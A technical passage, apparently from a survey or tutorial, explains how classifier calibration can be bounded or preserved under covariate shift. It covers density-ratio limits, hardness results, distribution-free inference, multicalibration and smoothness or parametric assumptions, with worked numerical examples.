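The other way to estimate target calibration is to estimate c(x) from source labels and average it over target inputs. Pathak, Ma and Wainwright (2022), in *A new similarity measure for covariate shift with applications to nonparametric regression*, study how quickly one can learn a function such as c(x) from noisy observations. They assume the function is smooth, meaning its values at nearby inputs cannot differ by much.

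If the density ratio never exceeds b, then n source cases are worth about n/b target cases. For groups A and B, b is 1.8, so this bound gives 0.56 of the sample, close to the effective sample size of 0.61. If the function's slope has a fixed limit and the input has k features, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to

(n / b)^(−2/(2 + k))

This is the minimax rate. The shift multiplies the amount of data needed by b, but the number of features can increase it far more. Halving the squared error takes about 2.8 times as much data with one feature, 64 times as much with ten, and 2,048 times as much with twenty. These figures are for learning the whole function, and its average over a level set may be easier to estimate.

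Pathak and colleagues also consider shifts where the density ratio is unbounded. They measure the shift by how little source probability lies within a given distance of a typical target input, and how quickly that probability falls to zero as the distance shrinks. The faster it falls, the slower the best possible rate of convergence. The estimate still converges to the truth in their setting, but the rate can be arbitrarily slow.

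### A density ratio of at most 2 can still be too much

So far, the difficulty has come mostly from large weights. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, prove that learning can require enormous samples even when every weight is small, if we do not know the weights. Redko and colleagues give the exact conditions:

- There are N possible inputs, and every one has at least half as much probability in the source as in the target. The density ratio is therefore at most 2.
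- Each input has one fixed label, which is the same in both domains.
- All target inputs have the same label, and the learner knows this but does not know which label it is.
- The divergence between the domains is zero for the class of two classifiers that always predict 1 or always predict 0.

Suppose the learner receives s labelled source cases and t unlabelled target inputs. It should have a target error of at most ε, except with probability δ, where ε + δ is less than 1/2. No algorithm can achieve this in every such case if

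s + t < √((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N)

If ε and δ are both 0.1 and there are a trillion possible inputs, the two samples must contain at least 775,000 cases in total. A trillion is about the number of possible black-and-white images with only 40 pixels. One labelled target case would be enough to answer the question.

A simple example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the source is uniform over all N inputs and the target is uniform over a hidden, random half of them. Inputs in the hidden half have one label and all others have the opposite label. About half of the source cases will have label 1, whichever label the target has. To learn the target's label, we essentially need an input that appears in both samples, because its source label is the target label. With s source cases and t target cases, the expected number of matches is s × t / N. If N is a trillion, two samples of 1,000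 would produce a match about once in a million attempts, while two samples of a million, the square root of N, would produce one on average.

Calibration has the same difficulty in this construction. A predictor that gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 for every input is calibrated on the source, but its calibration error on the target is 0.5. Unlimited data would reveal the hidden half, so the target curve is identifiable. But with samples much smaller than √N, no algorithm can reliably tell whether the right probability on the target is 0 or 1.

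Unlabelled target data can replace most of the labelled source data in this setting. Since the number of matches depends on s × t, 1,000 labelled source cases and a billion unlabelled target inputs would also produce one match on average. Ben-David and Urner prove a more general guarantee for an algorithm that keeps only the source cases whose inputs appear in the target sample, then picks the classifier with the fewest errors on them. The number of labelled cases it needs depends on the complexity of the class of classifiers and the desired accuracy, but not on N. The unlabelled sample must still grow slightly faster than N to include nearly every target input. The guarantee also assumes that some classifier in the class makes no errors on the target.

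Smooth labels limit the dependence on N, but the amount of data needed can still be very large. If inputs have d features between 0 and 1 and the labelling function has a slope of at most λ, then (λ + 1)^d replaces N in the lower bound. With λ = 9 and d = 12, this is again a trillion. The algorithm can sort inputs into boxes and treat nearby inputs in the same box as matches, but the number of boxes it needs also grows exponentially with d.

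Target data are unnecessary if the learner instead knows a class containing a classifier that makes no errors on the source. Ben-David explains in the lecture slides *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (2012) that a classifier's target error is at most its source error times the largest density ratio, so a nearly perfect source classifier is also nearly perfect on the target. Ben-David adds that the bound can become meaningless when some error is unavoidable. With an unavoidable error of 20% and a density ratio of up to 2, the bound allows a target error of 40%. If the target points have only a billionth of the source's probability, the source error must be below one in ten billion to guarantee a target error below 10%.

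### Certificates with an unknown density ratio

Ben-David and Urner's lower bound grows with N, so no fixed sample size is enough for every domain. *Certify or Refuse* proves a similar result for procedures that certify both a maximum error rate and a minimum share of target inputs answered. The minimum share matters because a rule could otherwise meet almost any error limit by declining nearly every input.

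The theorem assumes that the density ratio is unknown but is at most a known limit B, where B ≥ 2. The certificate must guarantee that a rule answers at least half of the target inputs and that at most half of those answers are wrong. The probability that the certificate is false must be at most 1/8. For every pair of sample sizes, there is a situation in which some rule could answer three quarters of the target inputs within the error limit, but any valid procedure issues no certificate with probability at least 1/2.

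Unlabelled target inputs are enough to estimate the share of inputs that a rule answers. The rule's error rate is harder to estimate because that requires the weights. Unlimited data would determine the weights in any given situation, but no single sample size is enough for every situation, because the density ratio can vary in arbitrarily fine patterns.

We can obtain a certificate if we divide the inputs into K groups before looking at the data and assume that the density ratio is constant within each group. This leaves only K weights to estimate. We estimate them on one part of the data and test each rule on another. In each test, we add a margin for errors in the weights to an upper confidence limit on the error rate, and check the answer rate against a lower confidence limit. The guarantee fails if the ratio varies within a group in a way related to the classifier's errors, and we cannot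 determine the size of the resulting bias from unlabelled inputs.

The paper tested this procedure in 1,024 simulated settings, or cells, with at least 1,000 runs in each:

| Procedure | Settings with a certificate | False certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights, with a margin for error | 8 | 0 |
| Estimates treated as exact | 1,024 | 190,914 |

Being cautious about the weights thus eliminated nearly all certificates. In one setting, the version with exact weights needed 16,384 cases to certify in every run, while the version with estimated weights needed 1,048,576, or 64 times as many. The two versions also differ in other ways, so weight estimation may not account for the whole difference. With about a million cases, the certification rate fell as the number of groups grew, from 100% for four groups to 72% for eight and zero for sixteen.

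A test on real data used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, as the source and NewsQA, which has questions about news articles, as the target. The certificate had to guarantee answers to at least 60% of the questions with at most 10% wrong. The procedure issued no certificate in any of the 2,000 runs, half with Meta's Llama-3-8B and half with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

A later check with target labels supported the refusals. At a 10% error rate, Llama could answer an estimated 5% of the questions and DeepSeek 21%, so more data would not have produced a valid certificate. The method that treated its estimates as exact issued a certificate for Llama in 99.9% of runs, although the actual error rate was about 28%. The test included no valid certificate on real data, so it provides evidence about when to refuse but not about how often the procedure can be useful.

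### Label probabilities at individual inputs

Checking whether a predictor would stay calibrated under every overlapping target would require estimates of c(x) for individual inputs. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) shows that without assumptions about the data, such estimates can remain very imprecise no matter how large the sample is, even if there is no shift.

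Barber studies confidence intervals for the probability of label 1 at a new input in problems with two labels. For a fixed classifier, we can take "label 1" to mean that its prediction is correct, so this probability is c(x). The interval must contain the true probability for, say, 90% of new inputs, whatever the distribution of the data. This is a modest demand because it only has to hold on average, so the interval may fail on some inputs.

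Suppose the true probability is 0.5 everywhere and no input ever occurs twice. One might expect a large sample to produce a narrow interval around 0.5. The following argument shows why it cannot:

1. Choose any number v between 0 and 1. Imagine another world in which a coin flip, made in advance for each input, fixed its true probability at either v or 1 − v.
2. The average probability is still 0.5. Since we see each input at most once, the data look the same as when every probability is 0.5.
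3. The interval must also be valid in the imagined world. The chance that it contains v and the chance that it contains 1 − v must therefore average at least 0.9.
4. This holds for every v. Averaged over all numbers from 0 to 1, the chance that the interval contains a number is at least 0.9, and this average equals the interval's expected length.

The interval thus covers at least 90% of the possible range on average, for any sample size. Barber's general formula gives the minimum for other constant probabilities:

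| True probability at every input | Minimum expected length of a 90% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 |

Barber also constructs a procedure whose intervals approach these minimum lengths when the label probabilities can be estimated well.

The argument depends on inputs not repeating, and *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) examines what happens when they sometimes do. If there are effectively M different inputs and n labelled cases, the shortest possible intervals have a length of order M^(1/4) / n^(1/2), provided that M is much smaller than n². With 10,000 cases, this is about 0.1 for 10,000 different inputs and 0.3 for a million, up to a constant factor. The intervals can shrink even when most inputs never appear in the sample, because a few repeated inputs show how much the label varies for a fixed input. If M is much larger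 than n², repeats are unlikely and the length cannot shrink to zero.

Barber's result does not rule out estimating a calibration curve. In the imagined worlds, the probabilities at individual inputs change but their average remains 0.5, and the curve depends only on such averages. This is why Gupta and colleagues could prove a distribution-free guarantee for bins that each contain many inputs. Assuming c(x) is smooth allows narrow intervals for individual inputs, but they may be invalid if the assumption is wrong. A distribution-free method cannot narrow its intervals this way even when c(x) is smooth, because they must also be valid in the worlds where c(x) jumps from one input to the next.

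## What can be promised without target data if the possible shifts are limited?

Without target data, we cannot compute the weights in the weighting formula, and the accuracy at confidence 0.80 on a mix of groups A and B can be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.95. We can narrow this range by assuming the shift is not too large. Alternatively, we can specify a family of possible shifts in advance and train a predictor that stays calibrated under all of them.

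### A limit on the density ratio

Let v(x) be the relative frequency of x among target inputs with confidence t, divided by its relative frequency among source inputs with confidence t. This equals w(x) divided by the average of w over those source inputs. The average of v over the same source inputs is therefore 1, and the target accuracy at t is the average of v(x) × c(x) over them.

Suppose v(x) never exceeds a limit G. Accuracy is lowest when the 1/G of the level set with the lowest c(x) gets weight G and the rest gets weight zero. Under any other weighting, moving weight from an input with a higher c(x) to one with a lower c(x) would lower the accuracy further. The lowest possible accuracy is therefore the average of c(x) over the 1/G of the level set where c(x) is lowest, and the highest possible accuracy is the average over the 1/G where c(x) is highest.

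With G = 1.5, the worst two-thirds of the level set consist of all of group B, which is half of the set, and a further sixth from group A:

(1/2 × 0.65 + 1/6 × 0.95) / (2/3) = 0.725

The best case is 0.875 by the same calculation with A and B exchanged. The table compares this interval with the one we get from a reliability diagram, which shows only that 80% of the predictions are correct:

| Limit G | Target accuracy if we know c(x) in A and B | Target accuracy if we know only the 80% |
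|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 0.725 to 0.875 | 0.70 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.60 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0 to 1 |

The last column allows for a classifier that is always right on 80% of the inputs and always wrong on the other 20%. With G = 1.5, the inputs it gets wrong can make up anywhere from 0% to 30% of the target.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, solve the problem for any bounded loss and for ratios with both lower and upper limits. A lower limit helps because it prevents any group from disappearing. If v(x) must lie between 2/3 and 1.5, then in the worst case 40% of the level set has weight 1.5 and the rest has weight 2/3, and the interval for groups A and B narrows to [0.75, 0.85].

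An estimate of the worst case can be too pessimistic if it uses individual outcomes in place of c(x). Suppose c(x) is 0.80 for every input, so no covariate shift can change the accuracy. Sorting the source cases by whether the prediction was correct puts every wrong prediction among the worst two-thirds, which gives a worst-case accuracy of 0.70 for G = 1.5. Gui and colleagues construct an example where the true worst case is no worse than the source average, but the estimate from raw outcomes is too pessimistic by a fixed amount at any sample size.

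Without assumptions about c(x), this pessimism is unavoidable if no input occurs twice. By the coin-flip argument behind Barber's theorem, the data could equally come from a classifier that is always right on a random 80% of inputs and always wrong on the rest, and the worst case for that classifier is 0.70.

All these intervals assume overlap. If up to 10% of the target's level set could lie outside the source's support, the lower bound of the interval from 0.725 to 0.875 falls to 0.9 × 0.725 = 0.6525, and the upper bound rises to 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 = 0.8875.

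### A limit over all inputs is weaker

In practice, people are more likely to have an opinion about the density ratio w(x) over all inputs than within each level set, but a limit on w(x) guarantees less about calibration at any one confidence. Suppose w(x) is at most 1.5 everywhere. The target could have no inputs from A at confidence 0.80, while those from B make up the same share of all inputs as in the source and other confidences become slightly more common to compensate. Then w(x) is 0 in A and 1 in B, which is within the limit, but all the target inputs at confidence 0.80 come from B, so the accuracy there is 0.65.

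This happens because confidence 0.80 has become half as common, so dividing w by its average over the level set doubles the ratio there. In general, v(x) can be as large as the limit on w(x) divided by the frequency of that confidence in the target relative to the source. If a confidence can become very rare, a limit on w(x) puts almost no constraint on the accuracy there.

The overall calibration error is easier to control, because confidence values that rarely occur contribute little to it. The error cannot exceed the target average of |c(x) − s(x)|, which is at most the limit on w(x) times the source average. For example, if c(x) and s(x) differ by 0.4 on 2% of source inputs and agree elsewhere, and the density ratio is at most 1.5, the target calibration error is at most 1.5 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.012.

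### The chi-squared bound

A limit on the largest ratio ignores how many inputs reach it. The chi-squared divergence, which determined the effective sample size, measures the typical size of the ratio's departures from 1. It also bounds the change in accuracy:

1. The change in accuracy at confidence t is the covariance of v(x) and c(x) over the source level set. This follows from the covariance formula given earlier, since v averages 1.
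2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is never larger than the product of the two standard deviations.
3. The variance of v(x) is the chi-squared divergence between the target's and source's inputs at this confidence.

Hence

|m(t; Q) − m(t; P)| ≤ √(χ² × variance of c(x))

where both quantities refer to the level set. In the worst case for G = 1.5, v(x) is 0.5 in A and 1.5 in B, so χ² is 0.25. The variance of c(x) is 0.15² = 0.0225, and the bound is √(0.25 × 0.0225) = 0.075. This is exactly the drop from 0.80 to 0.725. The bound is exact here because, with two groups, v(x) is a linear function of c(x).

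The variance of c(x) is the grouping loss at that confidence, so we could use this bound to limit the accuracy drop in future domains if we had an upper bound on the grouping loss. The method Perez-Lebel and colleagues use to study this hidden variation gives only a lower bound. The grouping loss can never exceed 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, which it reaches when every input is either certain to be classified correctly or certain to be misclassified. With χ² = 0.25, accuracy could then drop by 0.20, to 0.60. This is lower than the 0.70 in the table because the chi-squared limit permits a ratio of 2 on a small share of the inputs if the ratio stays close to 1 elsewhere.

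We can also apply the inequality to all confidences together. For a predictor that is calibrated on the source,

target calibration error ≤ √(χ² × average grouping loss)

where χ² now covers all inputs. Confidences that become rarer in the target cause no difficulty, because the calibration error weights each confidence by its frequency there.

Gui and colleagues derive the worst-case ratio for a wide class of divergences. For chi-squared, this ratio is a straight line in the loss, with negative values replaced by zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound is therefore tight when the line stays above zero and too pessimistic otherwise.

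### What the shape of the shift adds

The worst case in these calculations is a target that favours the inputs on which the classifier is least reliable. Real shifts have other causes. For example, if we know that a second hospital has older patients, we can reasonably assume that the density ratio does not fall with age. Gui and colleagues study such *isotonic* constraints, which require the ratio to be non-decreasing in some ordering of the inputs.

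A classifier predicts with confidence 0.80 in four equally common age bands. Its accuracies, from youngest to oldest, are 0.95, 0.65, 0.95 and 0.65. With G = 1.5 and no other constraint, the target accuracy lies between 0.725 and 0.875, as before. If the ratio cannot fall with age, the second band cannot have more weight than the third in the target. The lowest possible accuracy is then about 0.744, with ratios of 0, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.5. The highest is 0.80, because each high-accuracy band is followed by an older, less accurate one with at least as much weight.

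The paper's main theorem simplifies this calculation. We replace the loss with the closest function that never decreases along the ordering, then find the worst case using only the limit on the ratio's size. In the example, the four bands have error rates of 0.05, 0.35, 0.05 and 0.35. Averaging the second and third gives 0.05, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.35, and the worst two-thirds of these have an average error of about 0.256.

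This averaging also reduces the problem with raw outcomes, because random errors in neighbouring cases partly cancel and no longer collect in the worst part of the sample. When the ordering depends on a single number, the estimation error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. When the ratio must be non-decreasing in each of d features, the paper's bound shrinks only as n^(−1/d), which is very slow for large d.

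In a test with real data, Gui and colleagues predicted the quality of Portuguese wines, using white wines as the source and red wines as the target. The prediction intervals were meant to contain the true quality score 90% of the time. Ordinary intervals and intervals weighted by an estimated density ratio both contained it less often than that. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, produced very wide intervals with coverage far above 90%. When they also assumed that the true ratio rises with the estimated one, coverage reached 90% without much extra width.

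The estimated ratio came from only 50 wines of each colour, and the true relationship seemed to be only roughly monotone. The experiment therefore suggests that a rough ordering can be useful even when the estimated weights are poor, but it used unlabelled target inputs both to obtain the ordering and to choose the limit. Without target data, both would have to come from background knowledge, and source data could not show that either was wrong.

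### When the label rule may change a little

The same approach can protect against small violations of covariate shift. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Comparing survival prediction models with sharp bounds on Brier-risk differences*, consider a hospital that must choose between two models before it knows its own patients' outcomes. The hospital has both models' predictions for those patients, so it has unlabelled target data. Choi, Kim and Kim group patients by the pair of predictions and assume that the log-odds of survival in each group differ between source and target by at most γ.

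A γ of 0.2 allows the target odds to be between about 0.82 and 1.22 times the source odds. If a classifier has 80% source accuracy at some confidence, its target accuracy could then be between 0.766 and 0.830. Because the groups depend only on the predictions, γ must cover changes in both the mix of patients and the label rule. Moving from equal shares of groups A and B to 90% B lowers the accuracy from 0.80 to 0.68, which requires a γ of at least 0.63 even though every c(x) stays the same.

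Choi and colleagues compare models by their *Brier risk*, the mean squared error of the predicted probability. They prove that without a limit on γ, even the ranking of the two models cannot be determined whenever their predictions differ for some target patients. Suppose the models give a group of patients survival probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The first model has the lower risk if the true probability is above the midpoint, 0.75, and the second does if it is below. We can choose true probabilities that favour the first model in every such group, or the second in every such group, without contradicting the observed data. Covariate shift would rule out one of these choices for groups of inputs the source covers, but both remain possible for inputs it never produces.

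With γ = 0.2 and a source survival rate of 0.80, the true survival rate in this group must be between 0.766 and 0.830. Across that range, the first model's risk is lower than the other's by 0.003 to 0.016, so the ranking is settled. Choi and colleagues bound this difference directly because both risks must be calculated at the same survival rate. Subtracting separate intervals for the two risks would give a difference between −0.042 and +0.022, which leaves the ranking unsettled, because it pairs one model's risk at a survival rate of 0.766 with the other's at 0.830.

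In simulations with γ = 0.2, the direct method favoured the better model in 25% to 84% of runs, depending on the sample size and the share of patients with incomplete follow-up. Subtracting separate intervals did so in 7% to 20% of runs. The direct method almost never favoured the worse model, but its 95% confidence limits had coverage of only 81% to 86% when 70% of the follow-up times were incomplete.

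The method was also tested on two breast cancer transfers and one between successive trials in Wilms tumour, a childhood kidney cancer. With γ = 0.2, it favoured the newer model in 30, 11 and 8 of 100 random splits of the source data, compared with 1, 0 and 0 for separate intervals. These choices were consistent with the later outcomes, but those outcomes always favoured the newer model, so the tests could not show how the method behaves when the older model is better. In one analysis of the Wilms tumour data, the later estimate fell outside the interval for every γ up to 0.5. Because γ cannot be estimated from the target predictions, the reliability of the result depends on the clinical judgement used to choose γ.

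*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses a similar limit, Γ, for selective labels, where an earlier decision hides some of the outcomes. It bounds the average loss in the worst part of the population. The upper bound gives the label with the larger loss the highest probability Γ allows, and the lower bound gives it the lowest. At Γ = 1, hidden and observed labels have the same probabilities for similar cases, and the interval between the bounds shrinks to a single value. For larger Γ, the interval can stay wide even if we know the observed distribution exactly.

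### Naming the shifts in advance

A limit on the size of a shift tells us how badly a given predictor might do. If we can describe the possible shifts, we can change the predictor so that they do no harm. *Multicalibration* is the condition it must meet. Let H be a class of weighting functions h(x). A predictor is multicalibrated over H if, for every h in H and every confidence t that it reports,

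source average of h(x) × (c(x) − t) over inputs with s(x) = t is 0

We can replace c(x) with the observed correctness z, which has the same average, so source labels are enough to check the condition. If h(x) is 1 for every input, the condition is ordinary calibration. If h(x) is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the condition is calibration within that group. *HappyMap* (Deng, Dwork and Zhang, 2023) traces the idea to fairness research by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, who wanted predictions to be calibrated in each of many overlapping groups of people.

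Calibration carries over to a target whenever H contains its density ratio w. The condition then says that the average of w(x) × (c(x) − t) is zero at every confidence t. Rearranging gives

(average of w(x) × c(x)) / (average of w(x)) = t

and the left side is the target accuracy at t. We never need to know which function in H is the true density ratio, so a single predictor works for every target in the family.

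The classifier that reports 0.80 for both A and B is calibrated on the source but fails this test. With h equal to 1 on A and 0 on B, the average is 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 instead of zero. The predictor that reports 0.95 for A and 0.65 for B passes because c(x) equals t for every input in each of its level sets. It stays calibrated under any mix of A and B.

*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* notes that if the condition holds for two functions, it also holds for any weighted sum of them, so the class H effectively includes those sums too. Checking the two groups therefore covers every mix of them. No H, however large, can cover group C, because no weighting of source inputs can produce it.

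Approximate multicalibration is enough for approximate calibration. Suppose that, for the true density ratio, the square of the average above has mean at most α over the confidences the predictor reports. Then the target calibration error is at most √α. For example, if α = 0.0001, the error is at most 0.01.

### One predictor for many targets

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern et al., 2022) uses this idea to estimate averages in new populations, such as the rate of a health outcome at another hospital. The standard approach reweights the source data using a *propensity score*, another name for the discriminator's probability g(x), and requires a new model for every target. Kim et al. instead train one predictor on source data and average its predictions over the people in the target. The predictor is *universally adaptable* if, for every target, its estimate has at most slightly more error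 than reweighting with the best propensity score in a chosen class.

They prove that multicalibration over the corresponding class of weights guarantees this. Their main text uses a weaker condition, *multiaccuracy*, which averages over all inputs at once rather than separately at each confidence. Multiaccuracy ensures that the average confidence is right overall, but it doesn't ensure calibration. Suppose group A consists of two equally common halves, A1 with accuracy 1.00 and A2 with accuracy 0.90. A predictor that reports 0.90 for A1 and 1.00 for A2 has the right average for A, but if no other inputs receive these confidences, it is off by 0.10 at both confidences.

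To train such a predictor, Kim and colleagues use an algorithm called MCBoost, which starts from any existing predictor and repeats two steps:

1. Fit a simple model, the *auditor*, to the remaining errors on labelled source data, to find a weighting under which the predictions are too high or too low on average.
2. Adjust the predictions to reduce that error. Stop when the auditor finds no error above a chosen tolerance.

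If every prediction starts at 0.80, an auditor that can distinguish groups A and B would find an average error of 0.15 in A and raise its predictions to 0.95, then lower those in B to 0.65. For calibration at each confidence, the auditor must also account for the current prediction, usually by checking separate ranges of predictions.

Kim and colleagues tested the approach on US health surveys. According to a summary in *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026), the multicalibrated predictors did about as well as propensity scores, and often better, both overall and in subgroups. This is encouraging because the propensity scores required data from each target during training. But the aim was to estimate population averages, and a predictor can get these right while its individual confidence levels are wrong, as the example of A1 and A2 shows.

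Theorem 2.3 of *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* shows that multicalibration also guarantees accuracy under two further conditions on the class H. First, multiplying a function in H by the density ratio of any target in the family must give another function in H. Second, on any set of inputs that is not too small, if the true probabilities have lower squared error than the best constant prediction by a margin γ, some function in H must also have lower squared error than that constant by the same margin.

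If the predictor reports m different values and its average squared violation is at most γ⁶ / (256m²), its squared error on every target in the family is within 3γ of the best possible. For ten reported values and a squared error within 0.03 of the best (γ = 0.01), the theorem requires an average squared violation of at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. Measuring violations that small would take more than 10¹⁶ labelled cases, so the theorem is useful mainly as a link between multicalibration and the true probabilities.

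### Shifts that the class misses

The predictor that reports 0.95 for A and 0.65 for B is multicalibrated over the two groups, but not over the halves of A. Suppose half of the target inputs still come from B, but the rest all come from A2, the less accurate half of A. The predictor is then right only 90% of the time at confidence 0.95, so its calibration error on the target is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.

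Ye and Li prove a general bound on this loss. A predictor that is multicalibrated on the source within a tolerance α is multicalibrated on the target within α plus a constant times the distance from the true density ratio to the nearest one in the class. The distance is the square root of the average squared difference over the source. If the multicalibration is exact, the argument behind the chi-squared bound gives a sharper result for calibration:

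target calibration error ≤ √(average of (w(x) − h(x))² × average of (c(x) − s(x))²)

for any h in the class. In the example, the true ratio is 0 on A1, 2 on A2 and 1 on B, and the constant function 1 is the closest in the class. The first average is 0.5 and the second is 0.00125, so the bound is 0.025, exactly the calibration error. The predictor is unaffected by the part of the shift that the class can express, and a limit on the size of the rest bounds the damage.

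In simulations, Ye and Li tested MCBoost on curved subgroups and weightings that they had not given the algorithm. Auditors that made constant or linear corrections reduced bias and squared error only slightly, while decision trees reduced both much more. Even trees hardly reduced the bias when the groups differed in features unavailable to the auditor. A class can therefore be rich in the features it uses and still not include the relevant shift.

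### What a richer class costs

Adding functions to H protects against more shifts but requires more data. In Ye and Li's analysis, the number of labelled cases needed to guarantee a tolerance α is proportional to the auditor's VC dimension and to 1/α². Reducing the tolerance tenfold therefore requires about 100 times as many cases.

Rare groups need a smaller tolerance α. If the target consists of a single group, multicalibration bounds the average error by α divided by the group's share of the source. With a tolerance of 0.001 and a group that makes up 1% of the source, the average error could still be 0.1. If H contains every possible weighting, multicalibration requires predicting the true probability at almost every input, and Barber's theorem rules out precise estimates of these probabilities without further assumptions.

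Computation can also be a problem. Deng and colleagues show that their version of the algorithm needs on the order of 1/α² rounds. In each round, it must find a weighting that exposes an error or establish that none exists. They note that this search is at least as hard as *agnostic learning*, the task of finding a nearly best function in a class when none may fit the data well. MCBoost uses an ordinary regression method as its auditor, so it may miss an error that a better search would find.

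Improving calibration across groups can reduce overall accuracy. In Ye and Li's simulations, using more groups and narrower ranges of predictions improved calibration but could slightly increase squared error, especially when each combination of group and range contained few cases. Ordinary boosting, which minimises squared error directly, reached a lower error than MCBoost. Running MCBoost for too long also made it fit noise, so Ye and Li used cross-validation to decide when to stop.

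One recommendation is to build likely shifts into the auditor when they are known, and to use a flexible auditor, such as trees, when they are not. The advice to use a flexible auditor rests on simulations in which the auditor had access to the features behind the shift. At a new hospital, the shift might involve something that the first hospital never recorded, and the auditor would not have access to it.

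## What can be assumed about inputs the source never produces?

Multicalibration and limits on the density ratio both concern reweightings of the source, and no reweighting can produce an input from group C. In the target where half of the inputs at confidence 0.80 come from C, the accuracy of 0.40 + 0.5 × c(C) can therefore be anything from 0.40 to 0.90. To narrow this interval, we need an assumption that connects the labels in C with labels in the source. Alternatively, the classifier can decline to answer on inputs like those in C.

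### Smoothness

Suppose the probability of a given label changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs. Suppose also that L is 0.5 and that a new input is 0.4 away from the nearest source input, where the label has probability 0.9. The probability at the new input then differs from 0.9 by at most 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it lies between 0.7 and 1. This interval widens with distance until it covers every value from 0 to 1.

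Every source input yields an interval of this kind, and the true probability must lie in all of them. For example, a second source input at distance 0.6 with probability 0.65 lowers the upper limit to 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.95. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) derives such bounds for a related problem, estimating how well a policy would do if it treated patients whom an old policy never treated. It shows that only comparisons with source inputs can tighten an interval, because a bound that passes through another unsupported input covers at least as much distance as the direct one. With more data, the paper's estimates converge to the narrowest interval that the assumption allows.

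The assumption must be about the probability of a fixed label, because c(x) can jump where the classifier's prediction changes. Suppose the probability of pneumonia is 0.9 on both sides of a point where the classifier switches from predicting pneumonia to predicting no pneumonia. c(x) drops from 0.9 to 0.1 at that point, although the probability of pneumonia stays the same. If all we know is that the probability of pneumonia is between 0.70 and 1, then c(x) is between 0.70 and 1 where the classifier predicts pneumonia, and between 0 and 0.30 where it doesn't.

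Now suppose the classifier predicts the same label throughout group C, and the only useful source input for each member of C lies 0.4 away and has probability 0.9 for that label:

| L | Probability of the predicted label in C | Target accuracy at confidence 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 to 1 | 0.80 to 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 to 1 | 0.75 to 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.65 to 0.90 |
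| 2.25 or more | 0 to 1 | 0.40 to 0.90 |

If we assume that L is at most 0.25, we can conclude that the classifier is not overconfident at this level, but with L = 0.5 it might be.

Source data can show that a proposed L is too small, if label probabilities in the source already change faster than L allows, but not that L is large enough in regions where the source produces no inputs. Khan and colleagues therefore vary L to see how strong an assumption each conclusion needs. They add that choosing the distance also requires knowledge of the subject, since an outcome may be smooth in one set of features and not in another.

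Smoothness rules out the worst case in Ben-David and colleagues' grid of alternating points. Every source label is 0, and each target point is one unit from a source point. If the probability of label 1 can change by at most L = 0.1 per unit of distance, it is at most 0.1 at every target point, so the target labels cannot all be 1. The assumption is much less useful when inputs have many features. Two images that differ by only 0.1 in each of 100 features are a distance of 1 apart, so with L = 0.5 their label probabilities can differ by 0.5.

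### A correct parametric model

A stronger assumption is that the label probabilities follow a formula with a few unknown parameters. In logistic regression with one feature, the probability of label 1 at input x is 1/(1 + e^(−(a + bx))). The probabilities at any two inputs determine a and b, and therefore the probability at every other input, however far away.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation Is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study this case. *Maximum likelihood* chooses the parameter values that make the observed source labels most probable. It uses no target data and no weights. They prove that if the true label probabilities belong to the assumed family, and some technical conditions hold, the excess loss on the target is at most of order

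trace(I_T × I_S⁻¹) / n

up to a logarithmic factor, once the number n of source cases is large enough. The excess loss is the average amount by which the fitted model's log loss exceeds that of the true model. I_S and I_T are the *Fisher information* matrices of the two domains. The inverse of I_S measures how imprecise the parameter estimates are, and I_T measures how much those errors matter on the target. A matching lower bound shows that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

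The result holds even when the density ratio is unbounded. In linear regression with one feature, shifting the centre of the target inputs by 2.5 standard deviations raises the trace from 1 to 1 + 2.5² = 7.25. For the same shift, weighting reduced the useful data by a factor of 518. In the paper's logistic example, the source inputs lie on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions, and the target inputs lie on the same sphere moved a distance r in a direction that does not affect the labels. The two surfaces share almost no points, so weighting is impossible, but the excess loss is still only of order (d + r²)/n, again up to a logarithmic factor.

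A small excess loss also means good calibration. By Pinsker's inequality, if the excess loss is e, the calibration error is at most √(e/2), so an excess loss of 0.005 limits the calibration error to 0.05.

All of this depends on the model being correct outside the source. Suppose the source inputs lie between −1 and 1, and there are two possible curves for the probability of label 1. One is 1/(1 + e^(−x)) everywhere. The other is the same up to x = 1, then decreases as 1/(1 + e^(−(2 − x))).

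| Input x | In the source? | First curve | Second curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | yes | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | no | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.95 | 0.27 |

Source data have the same distribution under both curves, so with unlimited data, logistic regression recovers the first curve whichever is true. At x = 3 it predicts 0.95, which is correct if the first curve is true and 0.68 too high if the second is. Testing the model's fit on source data can't distinguish the two cases, because the fit is equally good in both. Assuming that the slope is never steeper than 0.25 doesn't rule out either curve. It only limits the value at x = 3 to between 0.23 and 1, a range that contains both curves' values. The only reason to prefer 0.95 is the assumption that the curve is logistic everywhere.

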